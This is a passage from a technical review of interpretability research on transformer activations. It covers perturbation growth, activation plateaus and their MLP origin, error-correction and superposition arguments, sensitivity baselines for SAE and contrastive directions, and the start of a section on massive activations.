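| Farid | Most stretched direction over a 16-token text | Largest singular value of each block and of the whole stack | For single blocks only |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | All directions at one isolated token | Effective rank of the product | Not applicable, since overall scale drops out |
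| Jaca and colleagues | Small random vectors at one token's embedding | Length of the change at each layer | No |
| Li and colleagues | One coordinate at one token | Change in each output coordinate | No |

### Whether the word "chaos" fits

In dynamical systems theory, chaos is a property of long-run behaviour. Trajectories stay within a bounded region, never settle into a repeating pattern, and separate exponentially from their neighbours, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive in the limit. Li and colleagues call large language models chaotic systems based on the test above and a second one, in which they set the smallest 5% of the activations to zero at every layer. Accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. This drop is notable because each change would be less than 1% of the vector's length if the coordinates were normally distributed. But they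 repeated the disturbance at each of the 40 layers, and we cannot tell from a fall in accuracy whether any one disturbance grew exponentially.

A positive exponent over a few dozen blocks means only that the total amplification is above 1. A linear map that doubles its input has an exponent of $\ln 2$ but is not chaotic. If a positive exponent were enough for chaos, Farid's untrained Pythia models would already be chaotic, since all their exponents were positive.

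The exponent also depends on the choice of units. Measuring the final perturbation in units 100 times as large lowers the exponent over $K$ steps by $\ln 100/K$. This shift vanishes as $K$ grows and is below 0.0005 after 10,000 steps, but it is 0.14 over 32 blocks and 0.77 over the 6 blocks of Pythia-70M. The final normalization also rescales the perturbation, so whether the exponent is positive can depend on whether researchers measure before or after it.

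The growth rate in Jaca and colleagues' experiment also varied with depth. It was positive in the first layers, near zero in the middle and negative at the end, so the average depends on where the measurement starts and stops. Their argument for chaos rests mainly on how texts diverge during token-by-token generation, where the same network runs repeatedly. A pass through the layers doesn't repeat the same computation, because each block has its own weights, and it ends after the last block. Farid likewise restricts the depth analysis to finite-time quantities.

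"Chaotic" has an exact meaning for the random networks of signal-propagation theory, whose width and depth can be taken to infinity. For a trained transformer, the measurements support only the more limited claim that small perturbations grow by a finite factor that depends on their direction, the text and the layers they cross. Whether a network is chaotic would be a better-posed question for looped transformers, which apply the same block many times and can in principle run indefinitely. Farid lists as an open problem whether the residual stream of such models settles into periodic orbits.

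## Activation plateaus and the sharp changes between them

The growth rates in the previous section apply to perturbations small enough for a Jacobian to predict their effects. With larger perturbations, the output often hardly moves at first, then changes almost completely over a short distance, then hardly moves again. The flat stretches are called *activation plateaus*, and the narrow zones between them are *plateau boundaries*.

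### Rotating a single activation

Heimersheim and Mendel recorded GPT-2 small's activations on web text and drew random activations from a normal distribution. They rotated both kinds towards random directions and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. For real activations, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. The random activations had no such plateau.

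Rotating a vector by 40° is a large change, since it moves the tip by 68% of the vector's length. Some of the flat stretch may come from the metric, because KL divergence starts flat even when the logits respond linearly. But that would flatten the start of both curves, so it cannot explain the contrast between the real and random vectors. The effect also appeared in distances between late-layer activations. However, the random vectors differed in length from the real ones, and a block's update turns a long vector less than a short one, so length could account for part of the contrast.

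Newer models also have low-sensitivity zones around their activations, although the contrast with random vectors is less clear there. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated activations of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B through a full circle. They passed the rotated activations through one or more blocks and measured how far the output moved per degree of rotation. The output moved slowly near the real activation and fastest at about 90° on either side. It also moved slowly near synthetic activations that matched the mean and covariance of real ones, so low sensitivity alone does not distinguish real activations from these synthetic ones.

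Real and synthetic activations differed when the circle passed through two of them. Two real activations had a barrier between them, a stretch where the output changes quickly, whereas two synthetic activations generally shared one region where it changes slowly. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair 93.8% to 99.6% of the time (AUROC 0.938 to 0.996). Finlayson and colleagues kept only the token itself and the marker that opens the text, so these measurements leave out most of the context.

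### Interpolating between two prompts

Janiak and colleagues moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's, in two OLMo models and three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They began with pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. In three pairs with different continuations, the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed close to its starting value, jumped, and then settled near its final value. One of these pairs ends in "call her" and "call him". Although the two words are closely related, the model's top prediction was "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him". The difference between the logits of these two predictions followed the same course as the output, so the jump also appears in the predictions.

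Three pairs of similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight curves. Janiak and colleagues infer that the two activations lie in the same *stable region*, their name for a plateau. The curves are consistent with that, but any smooth function gives a nearly straight curve between two points that are close enough together. They also divided the distance by the total change, which hides how small the change is. If the two activations share a plateau, the distance before dividing should be much smaller than for unrelated prompts. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because more capable models make finer distinctions between similar prompts.

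For a broader test, Janiak and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and recorded the steepest slope of each curve. A straight line has a slope of 1 everywhere, and a slope of 10 means that the output is changing ten times as fast as it would on a straight line. Three results stand out:

- In both model families, the curves were steeper in larger models.
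- In untrained OLMo models, the curves were nearly straight, and they steepened during training. The steepening levelled off earlier in the 1B model than in the 7B model.
- In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs with one above 10 had different last tokens.

The third result complicates the claim that stable regions follow meaning. In one of the pairs with low slopes, the passages end in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which share little except their last word. Janiak and colleagues intervened after the first block, where the vector at the last position has taken in context through only one attention layer, so it mostly reflects the last token. At that depth, a region may correspond more to a type of word than to the prompt's subject.

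Finlayson and colleagues studied activations deeper in the network, in Llama. Along the direction from the average English activation to the average Chinese one, they found two slow zones, one where activations produced English tokens and one where they produced Chinese tokens.

The effect of model size is hard to separate from the effect of depth. OLMo 7B has 32 blocks and OLMo 1B has 16, so a perturbation in the larger model passes through twice as many. Qwen2-0.5B has 24 blocks, but the two larger Qwen2 models both have 28, so depth cannot explain any difference between the larger two.

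The straight path makes the curves slightly S-shaped. Between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the direction turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. If the output changed in proportion to the angle turned, the steepest slope would be about 1.27. The mismatch of contexts is a more serious limitation. In the 1,000 random pairs, the model received the second passage's last vector while the earlier positions still held the first passage. Each curve therefore ends at the model's output for a mixture that no text would produce, rather than its output for the second passage. The hand-written pairs avoid this because their earlier words are identical.

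### Tracing the plateaus to the MLPs

A softmax can produce a sudden jump when an attention head switches from one position to another, so attention is the obvious candidate for the cause of the sharp changes. Shinkle and Heimersheim tested this in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, using pairs such as "The house was big" and "The house was in".

To find the depth at which plateaus form, they first interpolated early in the network and recorded the activations at every later block. Each block made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little sharper. Interpolating later, with fewer blocks left before the output, gave weaker plateaus. When they varied the starting block but kept the number of blocks between interpolation and recording fixed, plateaus appeared at every depth, so no single layer creates the boundary. Early blocks sharpened the plateaus more than late ones did.

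They then froze one type of sublayer at a time. First, they replaced the attention output at every block with its average over all interpolation steps, so that it no longer varied along the path. The curves hardly changed. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared. In this model, the MLPs are necessary for the plateaus, and variation in their outputs is enough to produce most of the effect.

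This does not rule out attention as a cause of sharp changes elsewhere. The experiment changes only the last position, so the keys and values at all earlier positions stay fixed, which limits how much attention can contribute. A perturbation at an earlier position could affect the prediction only through attention, but the experiment does not test that case. The results are also curves for example pairs, without averages over many prompts.

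Normalization seems to matter little. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large that Baroni and colleagues had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, and got almost the same curves. But in the original model, the residual stream gets shorter near the boundary, which makes LayerNorm more sensitive there. LayerNorm may therefore contribute to the boundary in the original model, and the MLPs may have taken over its role during fine-tuning.

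Shinkle and Heimersheim also computed the Jacobian of every MLP at each step of the path and took its Frobenius norm, which combines the stretching in all directions. The norm spiked at the plateau boundary, and the spike was wide in early blocks and narrow in later ones. Much of this narrowing happens because the earlier blocks pull the interpolated points towards the two endpoints, leaving only a few near the boundary. The Frobenius norm also includes directions that the path never takes, so the stretching along the path would be a more direct measure.

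### How mild nonlinearity builds a threshold

These findings suggest that the threshold is the product of many small effects. By the chain rule, the slope of a stack of layers is the product of the layers' slopes along the way. Suppose each layer has a slope of 1.2 at the boundary and 0.9 inside a plateau. After 34 layers, the slopes are

$$1.2^{34} \approx 490, \qquad 0.9^{34} \approx 0.03 .$$

The output changes about 18,000 times as fast at the boundary as on the plateau, although the two slopes differ by only a third within each layer.

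A small network with exactly these slopes makes the process visible. Let $t$ be the position on a path from one activation at $t = -1$ to another at $t = 1$, and let each layer be a skip connection plus an MLP with three ReLU units:

$$g(t) = t - 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1) + 0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(t+\tfrac13\big) - 0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(t-\tfrac13\big).$$

The slope is 1.2 for $t$ between −1/3 and 1/3, and 0.9 on the rest of the path. The layer leaves $-1$, 0 and 1 unchanged and moves every other point a little towards the nearer end. The table shows how several starting positions move when the layer acts repeatedly. Negative positions behave the same way with the sign reversed.

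| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 10 layers | After 34 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0062 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

After 34 layers, 86% of the total change in the output falls within the middle 1% of the path, but no single layer moves any point by more than 0.067 on a path of length 2. If positions are spread evenly over the path, a straight line explains 99.8% of the variance in one layer's output but only about three quarters of the variance in the output of the whole stack. The linearity scores near 0.99 that Razzhigaev and colleagues found for neighbouring layers are therefore compatible with sharp thresholds across the network.

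Measurements at a limited number of points will understate how steep such a threshold is. With 50 evenly spaced points, the number Janiak and colleagues used, the steepest slope measurable in this example is about 44, although the true value is about 490. A curve that never falls cannot show a slope above 49 at that spacing, so very sharp boundaries in different models would look alike.

The example depends on every layer having its steep zone in the same place. If a point passed through the steep zone in only one layer out of three, its total slope after 34 layers would be about 0.7, and no threshold would form there. Real blocks have different weights, so the architecture doesn't guarantee this alignment. Shinkle and Heimersheim's measurements suggest that it occurs, because the MLP Jacobians peaked at the same part of the path in block after block. Alignment could also explain why untrained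 models have no plateaus, since nothing would make random layers steep in the same place.

### Stable regions and linear pieces

Researchers call a region a *polytope* if no ReLU unit of an MLP switches on or off within it, so that the MLP is affine there. Plateaus are regions where the slope is small, so they differ from polytopes, where the slope is constant but can have any size.

In the example above, each layer has three linear pieces along the path and the 34-layer stack has 69, but there are only two plateaus. The pieces also vary widely in length, with 28 of the 68 slope changes in the middle 1% of the path.

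Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last MLP of Qwen2-0.5B had a different sign at the two ends of the interpolation. Typically hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates did, although the output crossed only one plateau boundary. The gates in this model are smooth, so a change of sign marks a bend rather than the exact edge of a linear piece. Janiak and colleagues call the count a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed, since it omits all the earlier layers and every gate that switches and then switches back. They conclude that stable regions are much larger than polytopes.

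The count doesn't quite show this, because it doesn't include where on the path the gates switch. By the last layer, earlier blocks have already gathered the interpolated points near the two ends, so most of the switches may occur during the jump. A single boundary would then consist of hundreds of switches, and we would learn little from the count about the interior of a plateau. Shinkle and Heimersheim's results suggest this. In GPT-2 Large, they counted the units that switched at each step and divided by the distance the MLP's input had moved. This density rose only at the boundary.

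The conclusion is probably still right, because the blocks just after the interpolation receive inputs that are spread much more evenly. If 5% of the 4,864 units in one such block switched at evenly spaced points, a flat stretch covering 30% of the path would contain about 73 of the switches. Counting each block's switches inside the flat stretches would settle the question.

### Why plateaus are compatible with expanding Jacobians

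Plateaus are consistent with the finding that blocks stretch some perturbations strongly, once the measurements are expressed in the same terms.

The first difference is scale. A plateau is flat relative to the distance between the two endpoints' outputs, and that distance can grow with depth. If it grows by 30% per layer while the relative slopes stay at 1.2 at the boundary and 0.9 on the plateau, the absolute slopes are 1.56 and 1.17. Every perturbation then grows at every layer, so all the exponents are positive, but the relative curve has the same plateaus as before.

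Whether a layer appears to be on a plateau also depends on the direction of the perturbation. The largest singular value of a Jacobian describes the most sensitive of thousands of directions, while plateau experiments follow one path at a time. Suppose a 4096-dimensional Jacobian multiplies one direction by 10 and all the others by 0.1. A random perturbation has only about 1/64 of its length along the sensitive direction, so it shrinks to about 0.19 of its original length. An experiment with random rotations would therefore find a plateau at this activation, even though the largest singular value is 10.

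The Jacobian also describes only the region immediately around an activation, and real activations usually lie in the flat parts. A plateau still has a slope, and small perturbations on it can have an almost perfectly linear effect. This agrees with Jaca and colleagues' finding that the change in the middle layers is proportional to the size of a small perturbation. But the slope on a plateau does not indicate how far away the boundary is. In the 34-layer example, the slope at $t = 0.5$ is 0.028, so the first-order prediction for a step to $t = -0.1$ is a change of 0.017. The actual change is 1.95, more than 100 times as large.

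### Gemma as a possible exception

Janiak and colleagues report similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma", but they give no data or explanation for the exception. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) report plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, their main model, and similar results in five other models. They do not mention the earlier exception, although Heimersheim is an author of both papers.

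The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Janiak and colleagues | Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Straight line to another prompt's activation | Rotation towards a chosen direction, at constant length |
| Where the path starts | After the first layer | At layer 2 |
| Where they measure | After the last layer | At the second-to-last layer |
| Prompts | Pairs of ten-token passages from books | 30 five-token passages from the web |

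The disagreement could plausibly come from where the measurements were made. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoided the last layer because of its atypical behaviour. Some of the disagreement could also come from what counts as a plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim record the angle at which the response passes half of its maximum along the less responsive of two directions. Even a response that rises in a straight line has such an angle, so the angle alone is not evidence of a plateau. Their evidence is that small perturbations have almost no effect downstream.

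Gemma's design may also play a part. Gemma models normalize the input to each attention and MLP sublayer, and also normalize the output before adding it to the residual stream. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) shows how Gemma can look unusual under one measurement and ordinary under another. Gemma 3 4B was only 2.2% from a reference value on the standard version of the paper's depth measure, but 23% to 35% away on four control versions. A randomly initialized Gemma 3 4B did not show the anomaly, so the design alone does not produce it.

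Finlayson and colleagues mention a difficulty with straight paths in models that normalize the update. At the far ends of these paths, where the activations are very long, a block does little more than add a constant vector. This is unlikely to explain plateaus between two real activations, because no point on the straight line between them is a longer vector than both.

There is also some evidence that activations are organized differently in Gemma. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into clusters and finds that Gemma's clusters follow particular tokens, while Llama's follow broader themes. This difference doesn't predict an absence of plateaus in Gemma. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens, so a model organized by token might also have sharp boundaries.

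The exception therefore remains unexplained, and it may be due to differences in method. Running both kinds of path on the same Gemma model, and measuring at both the last and the second-to-last layer, would show whether the plateaus depend on the path, the readout or neither.

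## Whether plateaus show that models correct errors

One influential explanation is that plateaus result from a mechanism that removes noise from a model's internal variables. A theory of how networks store concepts gives reason to expect such a mechanism.

### From superposition to error correction

Interpretability researchers often assume that each concept a model uses, such as the language of a text, corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, its *feature direction*. They also assume that a model has more features than the stream has dimensions, which is possible if the directions overlap slightly. This arrangement is known as *superposition*. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked what a network needs in order to compute with features stored this way. Together with the predictions that Heimersheim and Mendel drew from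 the theory, the argument has five steps:

1. An activation is the sum of a small number of feature directions out of a much larger set.
2. More than $d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space cannot all be perpendicular, so a reading of one feature's strength also picks up a little of the others. This error is called *interference*.
3. Each layer computes new features from these slightly wrong readings, and the error can grow exponentially with depth.
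4. A deep network therefore has to shrink the error along the way, by pushing weak readings towards zero and strong ones towards their full value.
5. Such a network should barely respond to small changes in an activation. A change along one feature direction should break through sooner than an equally long change spread over many features, because it pushes a single reading past the threshold.

The interference can be large. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.036. Heimersheim and Mendel assume that about 100 of roughly 20,000 features are active. If each has strength 1, a rough calculation puts the typical error in an inactive feature's reading at $\sqrt{100} \times 0.036$, or 0.36, and about 1,650 inactive features read above 0.5. Training can arrange the directions so that they overlap less than random ones, but it can't remove the overlap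 entirely.

A simple function that corrects such readings is

$$g(u) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(u - \tfrac14\big) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(u - \tfrac34\big),$$

which maps every reading below 0.25 to 0 and every reading above 0.75 to 1. It is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, like a plateau boundary. But it needs two hidden units per feature, which is too many for a network with more features than units. Hänni and colleagues prove that features can share units. One MLP layer of width $d$ can reduce the interference among up to about $d^{1.5}$ features, if we ignore logarithmic factors. By alternating these correction layers with layers that compute, a network can carry out a long sequence of logical operations without the error building up. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, likewise note that accumulating error confined an earlier construction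 to a single layer, and they describe another that removes the error.

The theorems show that networks with error correction can work in superposition, but not that transformers correct errors. The networks in Hänni and colleagues' proofs have no attention or skip connections, and their features are either fully present or absent. Their paper calls the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" of an error-correcting mechanism.

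### Whether the results need superposition at all

Lawrence Chan, a coauthor of Hänni's paper, argued in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report that two weaker assumptions predict the same results. The first is that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text, where the right answer rarely depends on small details. If a model sees the same exam question after different sets of worked examples, its activations will differ slightly each time, but to answer correctly it has to treat them all in nearly the same way, so each will sit on a plateau. The second is that nothing in training requires such consistency around activations that never occur, which would explain why Heimersheim and Mendel found no plateaus around random vectors.

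Chan also assumes that the model reads information along particular directions. A random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to all of them and so changes each reading very little, while a perturbation along one of them changes that reading a lot. Neither assumption requires the model to have more features than dimensions.

Heimersheim agreed that the experiments cannot show whether superposition is present, since he had assumed it and wanted to test error correction. He also replied that correct behaviour does not explain how the model is insensitive to perturbations. When he perturbed GPT-2 small at the twelfth layer instead of the second, directions towards real activations and random directions no longer had different effects. The difference must therefore arise in the layers between, rather than in the conversion of the last activations into probabilities. He concluded that explaining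 the results still requires some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind in the theory.

The two positions are compatible because "error correction" can mean two things. If it means only that later layers shrink small disturbances, then a plateau is error correction by definition, and the MLPs do most of it in GPT-2 Large. Chan's objection applies to the stronger claim that the layers remove interference between overlapping features. Plateaus alone can't support that claim. A more specific prediction is that perturbations along feature directions leave the plateau at smaller sizes, so researchers began measuring which directions a model is sensitive to.

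### Sensitive directions and the choice of baseline

A test of this kind would be useful even apart from the theory, because a concept can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it. For example, Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights makes the logical AND of every pair of its input features readable. If features are the directions to which a model is unusually sensitive, measuring sensitivity could separate the directions the model uses from those that only carry information.

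Many of the candidate directions came from *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In 2024, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that perturbations along SAE directions changed a model's output more than random perturbations did. But Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction also changed the predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. The difference between the activation and its reconstruction is what the SAE failed to capture, so the model seemed unusually sensitive to the SAE's errors, which Gurnee called pathological.

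Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced much of the puzzle to the random directions used for comparison. Both earlier studies had drawn them uniformly, although real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel had corrected for this by matching the mean and covariance of real activations, but their comparison had a different flaw. They perturbed along

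$$x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}},$$

where $x_{\text{base}}$ is the original activation. Moving in this direction adds the target's features but also removes the original ones, and removing active features has a large effect of its own.

Lee and Heimersheim replaced the direction with what they call a *mixture*, $x_1 - x_2$, the difference between two activations unrelated to the original. They perturbed the middle of GPT-2 small at about 2 million token positions and averaged the KL divergence. Directions that contained the original activation had a larger effect than mixtures, whether the other activations were real or random. Mixtures of real activations had nearly the same effect as mixtures of random ones with the same mean and covariance. The 2024 finding that GPT-2 is more sensitive to directions towards real activations was therefore probably due largely to subtracting the original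 activation. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report saying that he was less confident in it.

The correction may not settle the matter, because Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight-line perturbations. In a rotation, the part of the direction that lies along the activation drops out, so subtracting the activation doesn't change the path. Heimersheim and Mendel had also found shorter plateaus for real directions when they rotated activations. Rotating towards the new mixtures would show whether any of the original difference remains.

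The SAE errors also looked much less strange against the new baseline. In the middle of GPT-2 small, they had nearly the same effect as a mixture of the same length. In other layers their effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, and Lee and Heimersheim do not know why. SAE errors are not random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear map can predict about half of the error vector from the activation, and proposes that the SAE itself introduces part of the rest.

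All the SAE feature directions had a larger effect than uniformly random directions, but some had a smaller effect than the mixtures, depending on the type of SAE and how many directions it uses per activation. Directions from SAEs that use fewer had more effect. In the longer write-up of the same study, Lee points out that these directions may simply line up better with the directions in which activations vary most. Directions from SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions as well as, or instead of, its activations had no more effect than those from ordinary SAEs, even though they should be the ones that matter most to the model. By this measure, sensitivity is at best a weak sign that a direction is a feature.

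### Artificial activations

If plateaus come from separate thresholds on separate features, then any plausible combination of features should have a plateau, including combinations that no text produces. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* by building activations out of SAE directions. They took a real activation and replaced each SAE direction active in it with another that is active about equally often, keeping the original strengths. In another version, they also chose replacements whose angles to the strongest direction matched those in the original.

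One experiment moved 1,000 real activations towards artificial ones and recorded where the late-layer output changed fastest. The table compares the results with those for real and random targets. The last two columns give the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 when the results have the same distribution as those for real targets and 1 when the two distributions do not overlap.

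| Target | Average length at the steepest point | Gap from real targets, fixed steps | Gap, steps scaled to the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, with matched mean and covariance | 26.2 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| SAE directions chosen at random | 25.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| SAE directions matched for frequency | 24.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| SAE directions matched for frequency and angles | 21.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

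With steps of fixed length, matching the angles makes the artificial targets look much more like real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than an arbitrary collection of SAE directions. But the matched targets are also closer to the starting activation than the other artificial ones. When the steps are scaled to that distance, most of the matched targets' advantage disappears, and SAE directions chosen at random do slightly better than either matched version. Giglemiani and colleagues write that the matched versions do better here, but their own table contradicts this. All of the step directions also contain the original activation with a minus sign, the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified.

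The other experiment is more relevant to error correction. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed real and artificial activations towards random ones and recorded how far they could go before the distance in the last layer passed a fixed value. Real activations had the flattest surroundings. Artificial activations matched for frequency and angles had surroundings no flatter than those of random vectors, and those matched only for frequency had less flat surroundings than random vectors. Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus around activations made by adding and removing a few SAE features. The result doesn't refute their theory, because replacing all the features is a harsher test and SAE directions may be poor approximations of the model's features. It fits Chan's account better, because that account requires plateaus only around activations like those that occur in practice.

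### Comparing a direction with its mixtures

In the most direct test so far, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare two directions with mixtures of the same two, which avoids comparing the sensitivity of different directions. Their main candidates for features are *contrastive directions*, each the average difference between activations on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. *Finding features in transformers*, a post from March 2026, had already reported that three such directions had a much stronger effect than random or SAE directions in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

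The procedure for a pair of directions has three steps:

1. Rotate activations towards each direction in turn and measure how far the output of a late layer moves.
2. Record each direction's *plateau-breaking angle*, the smallest rotation at which the response passes a threshold, set at half the maximum along the less responsive direction.
3. Repeat with mixtures of the two directions in different proportions, after making the two perpendicular to each other and to the activation.

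Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions and $\alpha$ that of a mixture with mixing angle $\varphi$, where $\varphi = 45°$ is an even mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the curve

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

This curve is a *superellipse*. With the two bracketed terms as coordinates, it is a circle at $p = 2$ and approaches a square as $p$ grows. At $p = 2$, only the overall size of the perturbation matters, with each component measured relative to its direction's threshold. When $p$ is very large, the thresholds are independent, and a mixture leaves the plateau only when its component along one direction reaches that direction's threshold.

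If both pure directions break the plateau at the same strength, an even mixture must be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as strong to break it, where $p$ is the exponent. For wealth and gender in Gemma 2 9B, $p = 2.4$ and this factor is 1.06, so if each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30°, the mixture breaks it at about 32°. If the thresholds were fully independent, the factor would be 1.41. The next table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

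| Type of direction | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Median $p$ | Extra size needed by an even mixture at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences between activations | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
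| Directions of highest variance (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The random differences are the strictest control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compute them the same way as contrastive directions, except that they use pairs of unrelated texts, so the differences have the statistics of real activations but don't represent a particular concept. MELBO directions are weaker evidence because they come from a search for vectors that change a later layer as much as possible. Two directions found this way will usually change that layer more than mixtures of the two, whether or not they are features.

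The effect is small but consistent. The median distance between the measured points and the fitted curve was at most 2% in every condition, less than the 4.6% for contrastive directions. The contrastive result also held in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. The median exponent stayed between 2.11 and 2.50 across the models and across changes to the layers, metric, threshold, token position and source of text. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

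### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

The superellipse comes from a model of the response to a perturbation $v$:

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\Big),$$

where the $f_i$ are feature directions, the weights $w_i$ say how much each matters, and $F$ is some function of the total. At $p = 2$ the sum equals $v^\top A v$ for a single $d \times d$ matrix $A$, however many features there are. Such a matrix cannot make more than $d$ directions stand out from all the others.

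Three features in a plane, at 0°, 60° and 120°, are enough to show this. With equal weights of 1, the weighted sum of squared projections of a unit vector onto the features is 1.5 in every direction, so no feature stands out. If the first feature's weight is doubled, the sum is 2.5 along it and 1.75 along each of the other two. Halfway between the first feature and the second it is 2.25, so a direction that is not a feature gets a stronger response than two of the features.

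A higher exponent removes this limit, but a value above 2 is not always enough. In this example, the plane is so crowded that the three features stand out only if $p$ is above 4. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the directions overlap much less, so a lower exponent can be enough.

The fitted exponent is hard to interpret because small overlaps add up when there are many features. The superellipse assumes that all features other than the two being tested contribute almost nothing. Suppose that Gemma, with its 3,584 dimensions, has 20,000 equally important features in random directions, and that the true exponent is 2.3. For a perturbation along one feature, the other features together would then contribute about 1.8 times as much to the response as that feature does. Their contribution is nearly the same in every direction, so the fitted exponent would be about 2.1. A measured value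 of 2.3 therefore suggests a higher true exponent or fewer features of comparable importance.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also regard 2.3 as a probable lower bound, but their reason is that contrastive directions are imperfect estimates of the true features. They tested their method on a small network whose features they know exactly. It has 1,024 hidden units and 4,096 to 16,384 features, and it removes noise from inputs in which two features are active. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true features and fell to 2 as they rotated the directions away from those features. At a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features, it was between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for the language models.

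This shows that the method can detect error correction where it exists, and that slightly wrong directions can hide much of it. It doesn't rule out other causes of an exponent above 2. The toy network was designed to remove noise, and it has only two layers and an unusual activation function ($\tanh^3$). Even there, the gap between features and random directions was moderate. In the 8,192-feature version, a random perturbation had to be about 1.4 times as long as one along a feature to break the plateau.

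### What else could raise the exponent

Chan's objection still applies in part. If a model only read features linearly, the squared distance its output moves would be a quadratic function of the perturbation, so $p$ would be 2. An exponent above 2 therefore requires a nonlinear response tied to particular directions, which his two assumptions alone do not predict. But a model with fewer features than dimensions, where each feature has its own threshold and is perpendicular to the others, would also have a high exponent. The dimension argument requires more than $d$ directions to stand out, but the test covered only 33 contrastive directions, and Gemma has 3,584 dimensions. The result is evidence that features have thresholds, but it does not show whether they are in superposition.

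Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer two alternative readings of the plateaus. The model may have learned to be robust, so that later layers treat broad regions of activations alike, whether or not it corrects interference. Or real activations may lie on a *manifold*, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and later layers may move slightly displaced activations back towards it. In that case the model would correct errors without having fixed feature directions. Under either reading, contrastive directions still differ from the controls, but under the manifold reading the difference would result from the surface's shape instead of a list of features.

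They also tried to find features by searching for directions that maximize the exponent. In these preliminary, unpublished experiments, the search returned directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 appears to be necessary, but not sufficient, for a direction to be a feature.

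## Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Setting a few particular coordinates to zero can make a model write gibberish, even though a perturbation spread over thousands of coordinates can leave the same model's output almost unchanged. Some of these few coordinates are *outlier dimensions*, which hold unusually large or variable values on most tokens. Others hold ordinary values on most tokens but have a *massive activation*, a value thousands of times the usual size, on a few tokens such as the first.

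Massive activations do not always occur in outlier dimensions. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which had massive activations.

### Disabling outlier dimensions

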